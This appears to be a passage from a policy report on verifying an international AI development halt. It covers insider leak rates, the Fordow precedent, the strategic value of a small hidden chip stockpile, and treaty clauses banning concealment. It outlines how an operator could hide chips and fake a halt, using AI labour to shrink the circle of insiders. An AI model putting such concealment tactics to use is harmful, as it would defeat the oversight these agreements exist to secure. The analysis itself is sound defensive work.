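The bigger limitation in our operator's case is scale. It has 1,000 chips, and the covert projects in these estimates are 500 to 1,500 times as large. Its holdings are also below the 2,800 chips at which the scenario accounts for each company's holdings. Even if governments had traced 99.9% of all chips, there could still be hundreds of remnants like this one.

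### How long people can keep the secret

The assumption that each person has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the secret has a large effect on the results above. There is one well-known attempt to measure this rate. The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016):

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance that the secret is out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a year. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the FBI's use of unreliable hair analysis. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million.

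At Grimes's lowest rate, a secret has a 95% chance of lasting five years if about 2,500 people know it, and 25 years if about 500 do. Our assumed rate of 0.1% is four times his highest. With his rates, the 240 staff and users in our example would have a 0.1% to 6% chance of exposing the false halt in a year. The operator's overall chance of keeping it hidden for the year would rise from 61% to between 73% and 77%, and people would no longer be the verifier's best source of evidence.

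However, the formula has two flaws. It treats the group's combined chance of a leak as a yearly rate that can't exceed one, so the chance of exposure in the first year never rises above 63%, however many people know. Also, if the number of people who know the secret falls because some die, the calculated chance that the secret is already out may fall too, although the real chance cannot.

The data also have problems. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes people look less discreet than they are. But he counted 30,000 people for PRISM, which is roughly the NSA's entire staff. If only a few thousand knew about the program, each of them was more likely to reveal it than he calculated.

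Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, provides a rough check. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret kept by 30,000 people has about an 18% chance of lasting 15 years, so Biopreparat was lucky, but not extraordinarily lucky. At his highest rate, it would have had practically no chance of staying secret that long. A closed state with obedient staff is probably near the lowest rate, while a company whose employees can resign and talk to reporters may be near the highest rate or above it.

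A verifier can also raise the leak rate by offering insiders a reward and a new home abroad, which nobody offered the people in Grimes's three cases. And a user can accidentally expose a false halt by losing a laptop or quoting an answer that only the halted model could have written.

AI labor makes the secret easier to keep because fewer people need to know it. The hidden model can write its own support software, monitor the servers and sort its users' requests, so the operator needs fewer engineers. It can also replace some of the users. An intelligence service might need 200 analysts to read the model's output, but it could instead have the model summarize that output for 20 officials. If the number of people who knew the secret fell from 240 to 40, the chance that none of them exposed it in a year would rise from 79% to 96% at our assumed rate.

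But even with automation, the operator needs people to install servers, replace failed parts and guard the door, and they can see the equipment. Outsiders will still deal with the front company. Each person in a smaller group is also more valuable to the verifier, because they are likely to know most of the plan. This is a reason to concentrate rewards on the few jobs a false halt requires, such as server repair, instead of advertising them to the general public.

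### Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow shows how long a state can hide a single building from intelligence services that are looking for it. Iran built the plant inside a mountain near Qom, on a Revolutionary Guard base. Iran said work began in the second half of 2007, but satellite images led international inspectors to suspect it had started earlier.

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly and accused Iran of hiding it. American officials said they had known about the plant for some time. Iran apparently declared it after learning that it was no longer secret.

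The public therefore learned of Fordow roughly two to three years after construction began, and foreign intelligence services knew sooner. If such a site has an even chance of being exposed within three years, the annual chance is about 21%. That is lower than the 39% in our combined example, but it is based on a single case. The comparison also uses a site that was found, so it would miss any that Iran hid successfully.

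Most importantly for the verifier, Fordow was discovered before it began enriching uranium, which it did around the end of 2011, more than two years after the plant became public. The verifier would have no such lead time with a hidden AI site, which can start work as soon as its servers are connected. Such a site can also be much simpler to build. Fordow needed room for about 3,000 centrifuges under rock, while 1,000 AI chips fit in an ordinary commercial building.

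The intelligence services also had several years of practice. An Iranian opposition group had revealed another secret enrichment plant, at Natanz, in 2002, so the services had good reason to study new tunnels in Iran. A verifier checking a halt in the United States or China would have far more buildings to consider and might have no earlier violation to guide the search.

The officials who knew about Fordow didn't announce it at once. Governments often wait to gather stronger evidence or to protect a source. An agreement that depends on public accusations will therefore respond some time after intelligence services learn of a violation. Letting states request an inspection confidentially, without revealing how they knew where to look, might shorten that delay.

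### What a hidden remainder is worth

A verifier who can't find the last 1% needs to know how much harm it could do. Harack and colleagues treat how certain a verifier must be as a question of political options and tradeoffs. The answer depends largely on whether the operator wants to develop a better AI or use the one it has.

The case that a small remainder is harmless is strongest for development. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that ten times less computing power for research makes an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress go six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If that relation continues to hold for larger reductions, then:

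slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the reduction in computing power)

An operator that kept 1% of its computing power would progress 36 times more slowly, so it would make about ten days' worth of normal progress during a one-year halt. The covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have 1/200 of the roughly 100 million that the rest of the world devotes to AI research in the scenario. It would progress about 60 times more slowly, with a confidence interval of 18 to 120 times.

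In the scenario's comparison of plans, an unrestricted race from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over lasts about a year. A covert project at those speeds would need 18 to 120 years to make the same progress. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would need 10 to 44 years. These figures are extrapolations, but they fit Alexander's report that turning the hidden 1.5% into a decisive military advantage would take more than a decade. Rodriguez and Cox likewise say that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the monitored ones.

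That comparison is less reassuring for a halt. Under Plan A, the monitored projects keep improving, so a covert project falls further behind every year. Under a halt, honest projects stop improving, so even a covert project advancing at a thirty-sixth of the normal speed would eventually get ahead. The AI Futures discussion acknowledges this problem for a more drastic plan that would dismantle the chip supply chain. A covert project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little strategic advantage where monitored AI was widespread, but it might give a large one if there were no other AI.

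One reader of Plan A objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could already be too many. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about a quadrillion operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. A covert effort of that size would have the computing power of at least 1.5 million brains, and with a good enough algorithm it might build something far more capable than current models. The project replied that Plan A slows research on algorithms while letting monitored data centers grow because algorithms can spread to covert efforts and computing power can't. The reader then asked what would stop a covert effort from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. The question is fair because the slowdown estimate depends on research needing a lot of computing power. The project says it is uncertain about the estimate mostly because it doesn't know how fast software is improving now.

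A small remnant is more likely to be dangerous if the operator only wants to use its model. The remnant of 1,000 chips handles 6,200 conversations at once. If each is an agent looking for flaws in software, together they work more than a million hours a week, the same as 26,000 people with 40-hour jobs. An agent's hour may be worth much less than an expert's. But an attacker needs to find a serious flaw only once and can then use it against many targets, so a 99% cut in capacity slows the search without making it fail.

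The remnant could also help the operator's AI researchers in ways the slowdown formula leaves out. It could write code for them, review earlier experiments and design new ones to run when the halt ends. None of this needs a large training run. The researchers might therefore end a long halt with a list of tested ideas, while honest competitors would have only ideas they had thought of themselves.

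The danger grows with time in either case. Alexander lists better chips and algorithms among the main risks to a long agreement. He argues that once dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement that depends on verification can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. A verifier could account for this progress by lowering the permitted size of undeclared clusters every year, though few owners would welcome that. For example, if algorithms became twice as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to 8 after one year and 4 after two to keep the same ceiling on what a cluster could do.

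A tolerance of 1,000 chips may be acceptable for a six-month halt meant to give researchers time to fix a training environment, but it would be much too high for a halt prompted by a model's ability to break into computer systems.

### Treaties that ban concealment

A rule that makes undeclared chips a violation in themselves already saves the verifier some work. A halt agreement could also make other kinds of concealment, such as tampering with sensors, violations in themselves.

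The Cold War treaties provide the precedent. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analyzed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They counted 7 bans on concealment and 10 bans on interfering with national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that states use to monitor their rivals. All 17 were in bilateral treaties, such as SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and START. Under these clauses, each superpower accepted that the other would monitor it remotely and promised not to obstruct that monitoring.

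The three researchers conclude that such clauses would be new in a multilateral AI treaty, which may overstate their novelty. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, contains both kinds of clause, so the database apparently omits it or classifies it differently. Their analysis also came out of a two-day research event. It is still true that states have usually accepted these clauses when both sides had satellites and something to gain from using them.

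A ban on concealment needs exceptions, because ordinary building work also hides things. The ABM Treaty, for example, didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices. Data-center owners likewise have lawful reasons to put a roof over their equipment, encrypt their traffic or keep a customer's name out of the newspapers. A vague ban would let the verifier accuse almost anyone. It would be better to list specific acts, such as:

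- keeping AI chips off the declared inventory
- giving the verifier a false owner or customer
- setting up dummy servers for an inspection
- tampering with sensors
- covering cooling equipment that is normally in the open

Negotiators could go further and require operators to make satellite monitoring easier. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of certain missile garages within six hours so that satellites could photograph the inside. A halt agreement might similarly let the verifier ask the owner of a suspicious building to switch off its electricity for an hour while a satellite measures the heat. A hospital would have to refuse, but a warehouse could agree with little disruption. If the owners of buildings with no obvious need for constant power repeatedly refused, the verifier would have a shorter list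 of buildings to inspect.

These clauses help only if somebody is willing to invoke them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not called for challenge inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. They propose that certain anomalies in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. The threshold would need to be high, since the 490 innocent buildings in our example would also set off a sensitive trigger. But an automatic trigger would remove the delay when a government has the evidence and prefers to wait.

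A ban on concealment helps the verifier after a partial discovery, even though a state willing to fake a halt will also be willing to break the ban. An operator caught with 1,000 undeclared chips has to explain why it hid them. Without the ban, it can say that the chips were simulating the weather, and the verifier may spend a year trying to show otherwise.
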